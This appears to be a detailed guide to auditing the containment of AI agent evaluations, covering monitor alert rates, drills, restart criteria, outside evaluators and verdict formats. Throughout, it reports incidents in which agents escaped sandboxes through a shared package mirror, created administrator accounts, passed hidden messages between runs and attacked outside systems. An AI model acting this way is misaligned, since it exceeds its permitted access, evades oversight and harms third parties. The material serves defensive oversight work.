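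Saul (2026), who manages an incident-response team at Amazon's cloud business, recommends preparing a containment decision tree in advance, showing what staff can isolate without disrupting other work and the consequences of doing nothing. For an evaluation, the choices might be to stop one agent, all runs of a scenario, every run that shares a service with it, or all evaluations of that model. Where agents shared a message board, stopping only the one that triggered the alert would have left its discoveries available to the rest.

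### How many alerts are real

A monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Let $N$ be the number of runs and $T$ the number in which something really went wrong. The monitor catches a share $s$ of those cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean runs. Then:

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{sT}{sT + f(N-T)}$$

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found six true cases. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other runs would raise 141 false alarms, so about 4% of its 147 flags would be real.

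| Clean runs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% |

The review was easier than live monitoring in one respect, because nobody had to respond within half an hour. If a reviewer needs two hours to read a long transcript, 147 flags take 294 hours, or about seven working weeks for one person. Live monitoring also requires staff to be available at all times. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness.

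Reviewers who need two hours will rarely reach a conclusion in 30 minutes, so under a rule like OpenAI's most of these flags would lead to a pause. About 141 unnecessary pauses in 141,006 runs would be a minor disruption if each affects only one run. But if each pause stops the whole evaluation and the runs are spread over 30 days, staff would face about five interruptions a day and be under pressure to dismiss flags quickly.

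An error rate also means little unless the operator says whether it is per action or per run. The Mythos 5 run that published the package had almost 1,900 actions. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of actions, and its errors are independent, a clean run of that length has about an 85% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of such runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 1.9 million actions.

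#### The flags that reviewers dismiss

Of 147 flags, 141 were false alarms, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 96% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's work, and reviewers can easily get into the habit of dismissing flags. Anthropic began tightening its criteria for dismissal after its reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about training environments.

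A small sample of dismissed flags might not include one that was wrongly dismissed. If reviewers escalate five of the six real cases and dismiss one, there are 142 dismissed flags, and a sample of 20 has a 14% chance of including the mistake. With this few flags, the auditor should have someone reread all of them. Reviewers should record a specific reason for each dismissal, such as the rule that permitted the connection, rather than just "expected behaviour".

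A second automated reviewer can reduce the work. If it keeps all the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, people have about 13 flags to read, and almost half are real. But if it is built on the same model as the first monitor or the agent, it may accept the same bad arguments. National Law Review reports that the agencies recommend cross-checking key facts with models from a different family than the original model.

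The proportion of flags that are real depends heavily on the environment. In UK AISI's test, about nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean runs would have had about a 3% chance of raising any false alarms there, so almost any flag would have been real. Reviewers who had learned from sealed environments that most flags are false would have been badly prepared for an environment with open internet access.

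In a sealed environment, a simple network rule that raises an alert on any attempt to contact an unapproved address should produce few false alarms, because no legitimate task needs to contact one. Operators can stop a run automatically when the alert fires and reserve reviewers' time for judging what an agent intended.

### A drill with planted events

An auditor can measure most of this at once by planting events and timing the response. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills for control incidents, and CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* offers some precedent. Companies in the series talked through their responses to AI security incidents, and the second exercise tested a draft playbook. Discussion can show that nobody knows whom to call, but staff have to run the shutdown command for an auditor to find out whether it works.

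The auditor agrees on the plan for the drill with one senior person and does not warn the responders. A script simulates the agent, and every "outside" system belongs to the auditor, so the drill can't become a real incident.

| Planted event | Expected response | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox contacts the auditor's server | An alert, and the run stops | The server receives the request and nobody reacts |
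| One run leaves a file that another run reads | Staff stop both runs and look for others | Staff stop only the run that raised the alert |
| A transcript shows an attack just outside the scope | The monitor blocks it, or a reviewer escalates it | A reviewer closes it as normal for a hacking test |
| The monitor goes offline | Runs stop automatically | Agents keep working |
| The person on call doesn't answer | A deputy gets the page, or the run ends | The alert waits |
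| An outsider emails to ask whether an attack came from this company | Someone searches the traffic records and replies | The message goes to customer support |

Some events should happen at night or at weekends. All three of OpenAI's alerts came at a weekend (Saturday, June 27; Sunday, July 5; and Sunday, July 19).

The drill should include an outsider's question about an old event as well as a recent one, because outsiders may learn of an incident only months later. The Mitiga executive who criticised the federal practices in TechRadar cites a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, and a breach in Australia that OpenAI reported to the victim after 84 days. An operator that kept traffic records for only 60 days could not answer an outsider who asked after delays this long.

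Auditors can also put planted transcripts into the reviewers' normal queue. The auditor knows the right answer to each one, so the results show how often reviewers dismiss a real case. A perfect score on a few plants is limited evidence, because a monitor that catches ten out of ten could still have a true catch rate as low as 74%, with 95% confidence. Catching 30 out of 30 raises that floor only to about 90%. The plants also have to differ from well-known incidents, which reviewers could recognize from memory.

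After the shutdown, someone other than the responders should count what is still running and try the agent's credentials. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to test their containment procedures every quarter. Evaluators who change environments or models more often would need to repeat at least the shutdown test after each major change.

### When evaluations can restart

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, two days after its staff found evidence that agents had administrator control of the mirror. The staff's repairs to the server were sensible but did not address the agents' behaviour. The leaders of the response did not yet know that agents in separate runs were cooperating.

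The later restarts were more cautious and depended on the risk of each workload. After July 20, OpenAI reviewed workloads individually and did not automatically clear even the lower-risk cyber evaluations. Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations after it had deployed the blocking classifier, searched recent transcripts for escapes and moved high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation. It also resumed most of its paused training, but some high-risk environments had to wait for a manual review and others for an updated classifier.

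From these cases, an auditor could require the following before a restart:

- **A search that goes back past the first alert.** If staff had looked only at events since June 27, they would have missed two months of activity on the mirror. The search should continue until it reaches a period with no sign of the behaviour.
- **Removal of everything the agents took or left behind.** On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They could not have finished this work without a list of what the agents had touched.
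- **A monitor that catches variations.** Agents found a new way to exchange messages on July 8, so a monitor that recognised only the old method would have missed it.
- **Approval by more than one person.** AWS recommends this for restoring a quarantined agent. At least one approver should have no responsibility for the evaluation's deadline.
- **A small first batch, with a written condition for stopping again.** The watch should begin when the agents resume work. The first successful outside connection came about 47 hours after OpenAI's rebuilt mirror went online, so a 24-hour watch that began with the rebuild would have ended too early.

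## Who validates containment from outside

When an operator alone decides that its environment is safe to restart, everyone else has to trust its judgment. Four kinds of outsider could check that decision. A *security contractor* attacks the operator's defences to find weaknesses. An *incident reviewer* studies a single failure. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for a long period, with access close to an employee's. An *accredited auditor* would work under rules from a body that could withdraw the auditor's licence, but no such body exists yet for AI containment.

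| Outsider | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security contractor | The operator | The operator | The systems named in the contract | Usually little without the operator's consent |
| Incident reviewer (METR and Redwood at OpenAI) | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI chose the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | Transcripts, agents' messages and staff | Their own report, after OpenAI's redactions |
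| Embedded evaluator (METR and Accenture at Anthropic) | METR takes no company money; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR controls its methods; Accenture's terms are unsettled | For METR, roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | METR needs no approval; new evaluators do |
| Accredited auditor (proposed) | Undecided | A common standard, which the auditor can extend | Whatever the level of assurance requires | A standard report, with a full version for directors and some regulators |

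Most results from the firms that AI developers hire to evaluate their models stay private. Some of these firms' contracts bar them from publishing confidential information without consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

METR has published accounts of two similar exercises. In March, one of its staff reported on three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported on three weeks of the same work at OpenAI. METR says both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. The exercises tested how well the companies monitor their agents, which is part of containment, but not whether an evaluation's network is closed.

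### What METR and Redwood could examine at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR staff and a Redwood researcher to study the July attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt reports that they took no payment, in line with METR's policy, but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives it as July 7–13. That is closer to what the reviewers studied, because almost all their transcripts dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package mirror that day, but checking this was outside the reviewers' scope. By then agents had been exchanging messages through the mirror for over a month and had already used it to reach the internet, so the review period began after both boundaries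 had failed.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise went, and whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. A containment audit would mostly cover those excluded questions, so although the review is good evidence about the agents, it is weak evidence about the containment boundary.

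There was an argument for a narrow scope. The Decoder reports that METR's own framework for such investigations, published in July, allows limited early reviews because a full review could take weeks or months. Under the framework, investigators also assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. Nobody outside OpenAI has published such an assessment for the July incident.

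#### Getting a complete set of records

The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six. They first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That search was sensible for finding attackers, but it was a poor way to learn what the other agents were doing. After the reviewers described the gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The reviewers then revised their report substantially. An auditor's contract should include the right to ask for more data, because the operator may have selected the first set for its own purposes.

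The reviewers also tested whether the larger set was complete. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced all 100 to agents in the set, about 3% of the board's messages, or roughly 2,000, could still have come from other agents. An auditor can check network records the same way, by picking random connections from the firewall's log and tracing each to a run.

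OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, so the reviewers couldn't query it or replay its decisions. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not collect it themselves.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and for some time no one noticed that one analysis had missed a large amount of data. The reviewers could not rule out that the model had misled them. They had good reasons for using it, including speed and OpenAI's high usage limits, but an auditor who has a choice should use a model from another developer.

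#### Editing the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It allowed the published report to include 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The published report states that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those it mentions. This statement is useful because readers can't judge redactions they don't know about.

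The reviewers also disclose that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. METR had taken no fee, so the episode shows that an evaluator can depend on a company for access even when it doesn't depend on it for money.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony, as investigators have after a plane crash. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had restricted any information that METR and Redwood needed. The published report partly answers that question by listing the exclusions, but it can't show whether OpenAI held relevant records that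 the reviewers didn't know to request.

### The reviews that followed

METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents by early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's proposed method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying how training might have encouraged the behaviour. The review was useful before it produced any findings, because Anthropic's staff found the January incident while gathering material for it.

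METR's list of updates still showed no report on these incidents in late November. The list also leaves out the August report on OpenAI, so METR may have published a report on the incidents without listing it. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5. They cover the sections on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research, so they don't replace an account of what went wrong in Irregular's environments.

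UK AISI said it would seek a review of its own conduct after its July incident, but it is unclear whether that review has taken place. A useful review would check the new network controls directly and examine why nobody had reconsidered open internet access earlier.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Incident reviewers arrive after the damage and see what the operator collects for them. An embedded evaluator could inspect an environment before a run and ask the people who built it how it works. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk teams.

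Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. A containment auditor can mostly do without customer data and architecture details. Privilege could be a bigger problem, because a company's lawyers may commission the investigation of an incident and then treat the results as privileged. Before starting, the auditor should settle whether incident reports and the records behind them are excluded as privileged.

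Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, though it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Newer partners have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

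These terms came after a dispute. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But the Indian Express reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as recently as October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators already known to the company controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't ask to approve the full text.

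Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside large banks. This makes the current arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory.

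Krell is clearly right about transcripts. Anthropic's wider search for incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and six people each reading one a minute would need almost 13 working years. But a connection test takes minutes, and one evaluator could repeat it in many environments in a week. Six people could therefore check a good deal of Anthropic's containment if they spent their time on live settings and path tests, although METR's remit covers much more than containment.

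### How independent a paid evaluator can be

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes tests of models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies also have a joint business group, which they announced in December 2025.

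On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published an open letter on what independence requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and no payment should depend on the findings. The letter later passed 200 signatures, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which adds that signatories want broad access and protection from retaliation.

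Anthropic could pay Accenture a fixed fee without breaking the letter's condition on payment, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The joint business group is harder to reconcile with the letter. If the group is significant to Accenture, a damaging report could cost the firm more than the evaluation contract is worth. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, evaluators shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on the company they assess.

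Financial auditing makes much the same distinction. Companies normally pay their own auditors, but after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit.

#### The case for starting with paid partners

No settled system exists for funding evaluators. Anthropic says it will pay them directly for now, mainly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but agrees that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it is awkward to announce an arrangement while conceding that it should work differently.

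ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive, that Accenture will work with other developers, and that Anthropic expects laboratories to use several evaluators at once. A large consultancy can hire people faster than a non-profit, which partly answers Krell's objection about numbers.

Urgency justifies paying an evaluator better than it justifies choosing Accenture. Paying someone may have been the only quick way to begin, but Accenture had an existing business tie. Several evaluators would help if they examined the same environments and published separately. Giving each a different topic would help much less, because nobody could compare their conclusions.

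Evaluators that take no money from developers also face doubts about their independence. METR says it takes none from AI companies or their executives, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Banning company fees doesn't settle this objection, but disclosing such ties helps, as do *cooling-off periods*, during which people who leave a developer can't audit it, or people who leave an auditor can't join a developer it assessed.

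Readers of a containment audit should give more weight to a conflicted evaluator's unfavorable findings than to its favorable ones. If Accenture reported an open connection in an Anthropic environment, the report would be more credible because it went against Accenture's commercial interest. If Accenture reported that every connection was closed, readers would want to see the test results or hear from a second evaluator.

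### What the assurance levels would mean for containment

An audit can range from an afternoon reviewing a company's documents to a year examining its live systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At low levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's claims and covers more of the organisation.

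The levels apply to safety and security in general. The right-hand column below is one way to apply them to evaluation environments.

| Level | The proposal | Possible containment evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline | Connection tests in an environment that the operator selects, plus its own design documents and test results |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers, with deeper access and less reliance on their statements | Tests in environments that the auditor picks from a full list, including vendors'; live settings; private interviews; an unannounced drill |
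| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible; the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Network records that the auditor collects independently, across all environments and over time |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Proof that the inspected environments are the ones in use, and that no run happened elsewhere |

AAL-2 would probably have added the most in 2026. An AAL-1 audit of Anthropic could have approved an internal environment without examining any of Irregular's. An AAL-2 auditor with a full list of environments could have chosen one of Irregular's and found the open connection. At OpenAI, an AAL-2 auditor could have tested the package mirror as well as the sandboxes.

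AAL-4 deals with companies that deceive their auditors. The operators in the 2026 incidents failed to notice what was wrong with their environments, and there is little sign that they tried to deceive an auditor. Protection against deception would matter more if a company stood to lose a licence or a large contract by failing an audit.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and they want the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. A passing containment audit could lapse after any change that calls for new boundary tests. An annual certificate without such conditions would have been little use at OpenAI, where the rebuilt mirror held for less than two days.

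The proposal also recommends an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. This body would be modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of public companies. Standard terms of engagement would keep companies from shopping around for the most lenient auditor. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems. These organisations could gain work from the scheme, but would also have to submit to it. California's SB 813 could provide a legal basis for part of the scheme. The legislature has advanced the bill, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

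### When developers share an evaluator

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all relied on Irregular. Its mistakes could therefore affect all three companies, even though each might have thought of its outside tests as separate from its rivals' tests.

The developers learned of the problem one at a time. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and the OpenAI and Meta cases became public in the first week of August. A contract could require a vendor that learns of a containment fault to alert every client within a day. The alert could describe the fault and the affected environments without identifying the client that found it.

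IT Brief New Zealand reports that Irregular has been conducting its own investigation. Irregular blames a single scenario, but this explanation conflicts with Anthropic's account. Someone with access to Irregular's records for every client could check which account is right.

Developers' efforts to protect their secrets could prevent this. One measure under discussion in the talks The Indian Express describes would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Preventing leaks to rivals is a reasonable aim, but an evaluator confined to one developer can see only that developer's part of a shared vendor's work. The simplest solution is to audit the vendor directly and give the result to all its clients. Cloud and payroll companies already do something similar with SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a supplier's controls once for many customers.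 A *Type I* report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a *Type II* report also tests whether they worked over a period. Containment audits need to be Type II because settings change between runs.

METR is a shared evaluator too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A flaw in METR's methods could therefore affect conclusions about all four developers, and a break-in at METR could expose all of them.

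METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts what it holds into four tiers, from published data up to details such as model architectures, release dates and internal incidents. It puts keys to models without production safeguards in the second-highest tier. An outside evaluator with those keys could itself cause a containment failure, so an audit of a developer should also cover the evaluator's sandboxes and stored keys.

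### Protecting secrets without hiding the result

A containment auditor ends up with a map of the environment, a list of its weak points and possibly a way to run an unsafeguarded model. Publishing all of this would help attackers, but readers would have only the auditor's opinion to rely on if the auditor published none of it.

One compromise is to let the auditor see everything relevant but publish less. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages affected the argument. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor can also report a failure immediately and withhold the technical details until the operator has fixed the flaw.

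Containment may be easier to audit this way than the models themselves. Whether a sandbox can reach an outside server has nothing to do with how a model was trained, and a rival could learn very little from the answer. An operator that refuses to publish even this result should have to explain what secret it would reveal.

Outsiders can also repeat some checks without any special access.

| Check | What has to be public or shared | What it leaves open |
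|---|---|---|
| Search for real owners of invented names | The names in the prompts and files | Whether the list is complete |
| Compare the operator's timeline with a victim's | Both accounts, with times | Activity that no victim recorded |
| Run connection tests on a copy of the environment | Its code and settings, with keys removed | Whether the live environment matches |
| Recalculate incident rates | The number of runs and how the operator counted them | Whether any runs are missing |
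| Watch a server for traffic from the sandbox | An address that the outsider supplies for the test | Whether the operator ran the test in the real environment |

Comparing timelines has already worked once. METR and Redwood found in the transcripts that agents lost access to Hugging Face's systems on July 13, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off. The records came from two different companies, so the match is better evidence than either account alone. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's report includes code and evidence from its own systems, whereas OpenAI's is almost all text and omits the exact prompt. Without that prompt, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's instructions set clear limits.

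The server test could become routine. Before an evaluation, an outsider would give the operator an address that nobody else knows. The operator would try to reach it from the sandbox, and the outsider would publish whether anything arrived. The outsider wouldn't need to see the model, the tasks or the network map. But an empty log could also mean that the operator never ran the test, or ran it in a different sandbox. An embedded evaluator could watch the test and confirm that it ran in the right sandbox, without revealing anything secret.

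## Recording evidence and writing the verdict

If a test message sent from a sandbox never reaches an outside server, the auditor has learned only that one route was closed at one time. Someone deciding whether to run thousands of agents for a month needs to know much more. The auditor has to base a verdict about that larger run on such narrow results, and readers can rely on the verdict only if they can see what the tests covered.

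### What the claim should contain

"The environment is isolated" is a poor verdict because it can be true in one sense and still mislead. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection in July 2026, yet agents got out. When Coder's chief executive reviewed the public disclosures for TechRadar, he found the agents' computing environment described only as "highly isolated", with no mechanism named, so nobody could have tested the description.

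Siddik argues that an isolation claim means something only if it states the configuration, the agent's privileges, the permitted egress and the threat model, which is the kind of attacker the controls have to stop. An auditor should also state how long the claim lasts. Suppose that the operator of the invented evaluation used earlier has closed its package mirror's outside access and wants the auditor to confirm this claim:

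> In build 14, no component can connect to a destination outside its approved list. The agent is Model Q without its cyber classifiers. It has a command shell, Python and permission to download from the package mirror. The agent would have to defeat at least two components to reach any outside system. We assume the agent works alone for up to 40 hours. This verdict expires on December 4, or sooner if a listed event occurs.

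Readers can tell from the assumption that each agent works alone that the verdict doesn't cover agents that pool their discoveries, as OpenAI's did. An operator planning to run thousands of agents through one shared mirror would know to ask for more tests.

Singh and colleagues separate the property an experiment tested from the conclusion people want to draw about real use. In a containment audit, the tested property might be that all 60 attempts to reach closed destinations failed, and the conclusion might be that the evaluation can start. That conclusion follows only if the list of destinations was complete, the live environment matches the tested one, and nobody changes the rules afterwards. If the auditor writes these assumptions down, a critic can challenge each one separately.

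### The record each run should leave

A verdict on build 14 is useful only if people can later tell which runs used build 14. A column in SC Media proposes that every evaluation run leave a "receipt", much as software teams record which version they released, what settings it had and who approved it. The table adapts that proposal to the invented evaluation.

| Field | Example | Question it answers later |
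|---|---|---|
| Run and dates | Run 417, November 6–7 | Did the run overlap with a fault? |
| Environment and harness versions | Build 14, harness 3.2 | Did it use the faulty version? |
| Network rules in force | Copy of the live firewall rules at the start, plus any changes | What could the agent reach? |
| Targets | Two named machines | Did the agent attack anything else? |
| Model version | Model Q, October 28 | Does the verdict cover this model? |
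| Safeguards removed | Cyber classifiers off, safety training kept | Did anyone remove more than agreed? |
| Shared services | Mirror 2, also used by 300 other runs | Which other runs might the fault affect? |
| Approver | Name, date and the verdict relied on | Who accepted the risk? |
| Log location | Storage reference and deletion date | Where is the evidence, and for how long? |

The platform should write the evidence record automatically and store it where the agent can't change it. The record should include a copy of the network rules in force rather than the intended ones.

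Repeating a run later is a poor substitute for keeping a record of it. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in a NIST workshop warned that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. They also wanted detailed records of supporting infrastructure and outside suppliers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may revise its log guidance, and that the revision may cover this kind of forensic evidence.

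Operators also need to keep records long enough to investigate incidents discovered months later. Mitiga's chief operating officer, writing in TechRadar, says Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when logs kept for only six months would already have been deleted. Keeping logs for a year would have covered both cases. The receipts are small enough to keep much longer.

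### Learning later that a run was affected

Suppose a vendor discovers on November 20 that a firewall rule in build 12 let traffic out between September 3 and September 17. A customer ran tests on that build, but the customer's data and passwords are safe. The usual incident clause covers harm to the customer's own engagement, so the vendor might not have to tell the customer anything.

The customer still needs to know, because its agents may have attacked somebody. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that they didn't, since neither of the victims Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. The agents may also have looked up answers online, in which case the customer may have published an invalid score.

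SC Media's column proposes two contract terms. The vendor would have to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, harness or shared service, even if the vendor found the fault during someone else's test. Customers could also require the vendor to check their past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. A useful notice would list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside traffic, the evidence the vendor has examined, and any evidence it can't find.

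A vendor has to prepare for such requests. Otherwise, the logs may have expired by the time anyone asks, or the team that ran the tests may never have recorded which build it used.

The column would limit notification to "material" defects, so that customers don't hear about every minor bug. This is sensible, but it lets the vendor decide, after something has gone wrong, whether the defect was material. The contract could instead require notice whenever a control named in the verdict was not in force, even if the vendor has found no harm. Participants in the NIST workshop also asked for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities.

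### A score, a rating or an argument

A single score, which a buyer comparing environments would probably like, would hide differences in strength between layers of containment. The agent sandbox taxonomy of March 2026 rates seven layers separately: isolation of the agent's code, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, control over harmful actions, and observability. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, its author's introduction, gives the following strength scores, from 0 to 4. The averages are not part of the taxonomy and count a missing score as 0.

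| Product | Code | Resources | Files | Network | Credentials | Actions | Observability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Code | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| nono | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| E2B with Warden | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 |

E2B has a higher average score than Claude Code but a weaker network boundary, so someone who wanted to keep agents off the internet would choose wrongly if they went by the average. The taxonomy's test for data theft instead requires a score of at least 2 for each of files, network and credentials. E2B fails this test because the agent can read any secrets stored in its environment.

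The taxonomy also scores each layer on how finely an operator can set its controls. Fine control matters when a task needs one website, because an on-off switch would make the operator either block the task or allow access to everything.

#### Combining the layers

The last row of the table combines two products by taking the higher score at each layer. The combined score is valid only if the agent can't bypass the stronger product. If Warden guards the credentials on one route and the agent has another, only E2B's protection applies on the second route, and it scores 1. An auditor therefore has to check the combination as installed.

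Singh and colleagues use the lowest grade to limit what an auditor may conclude. In their rule, $D$ is the claim, $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ is the set of things that must all hold for it to be true, and $e(d)$ is the strength of the evidence for each:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = \min_{d \in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

If a claim about E2B with Warden depended on all seven layers, the network layer's score of 2 would cap it, however well the agent's code was isolated. An auditor can use both methods, using the higher score for two products within one layer and the lowest layer's score to limit the overall claim.

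Singh and colleagues prefer verbal ratings to numerical ones because they think a number would suggest more precision than the evidence usually supports. For containment, "strong" requires a tested boundary and a tested way to intervene. A documented control that nobody has fully validated is rated "moderate", and the auditor treats one with too little public evidence as "absent" when drawing conclusions. By that standard, most of the taxonomy's ratings would be moderate at best, because its contributors inferred nearly all of them from documentation. However, the project supplies a probe that users can run to check a real sandbox.

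Coder's chief executive found two other gaps. The taxonomy has no layer for responding to a containment failure, such as by shutting down agents or replacing credentials. It also rates the quality of the logs without measuring how quickly an alert reaches a person. OpenAI's environment could have scored well for logging in June even though responders let the run continue.

He tried to rate that environment from public information. He could estimate a 2 for the network and a 0 or 1 for credentials, but found nothing about files or resource limits. The exercise was useful mainly because it produced a precise list of questions for OpenAI.

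#### Making the case in full

Siddik proposes a *containment argument* for each configuration. It would set out the tools, privileges, egress and threat model, then give a "measured or justified" limit on the chance of escape. Evaluators could measure the limit by running trials, although even 1,000 clean runs would leave a lot of doubt. They could also justify a limit from the design, for instance by showing that every escape route requires two independent failures.

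This format can include what the ratings omit, such as response times and links between runs. But readers can miss a weak assumption in a long argument, and they can't easily compare two arguments. An escape rate can also look exact even though it came from an older model or an easier task. Siddik proposes the containment argument as a goal for research and doesn't give a worked example. He notes that existing methods support claims about restricted settings better than claims about agents that can find or install new tools during a run.

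The auditor should write the containment verdict as an argument and use the layer ratings to show where that argument is weak. Adding a single overall score gives readers nothing they could safely act on.

### A specimen finding

An argument depends on individual findings. This finding is about the invented evaluation's log store, which sends metrics to an outside company through a firewall exception.

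| Part | Finding 3: the log store can contact unapproved addresses |
|---|---|
| Claim | No component can connect to a destination outside its approved list. |
| Test | On November 3, the auditor took control of the log store in build 14 and tried to contact a server that the auditor owns. |
| Evidence | The server received the request at 14:12 UTC. The firewall's log shows that rule 31 allowed it. The rule names the log store but sets no limit on the destination. No alert followed. |
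| Exception | On May 6, the head of infrastructure approved traffic to the metrics company. The approval has no expiry date and does not cover other destinations. |
| Severity | High. An agent would first have to defeat the grader and the log store, but nothing behind them would stop it and nobody would know. |
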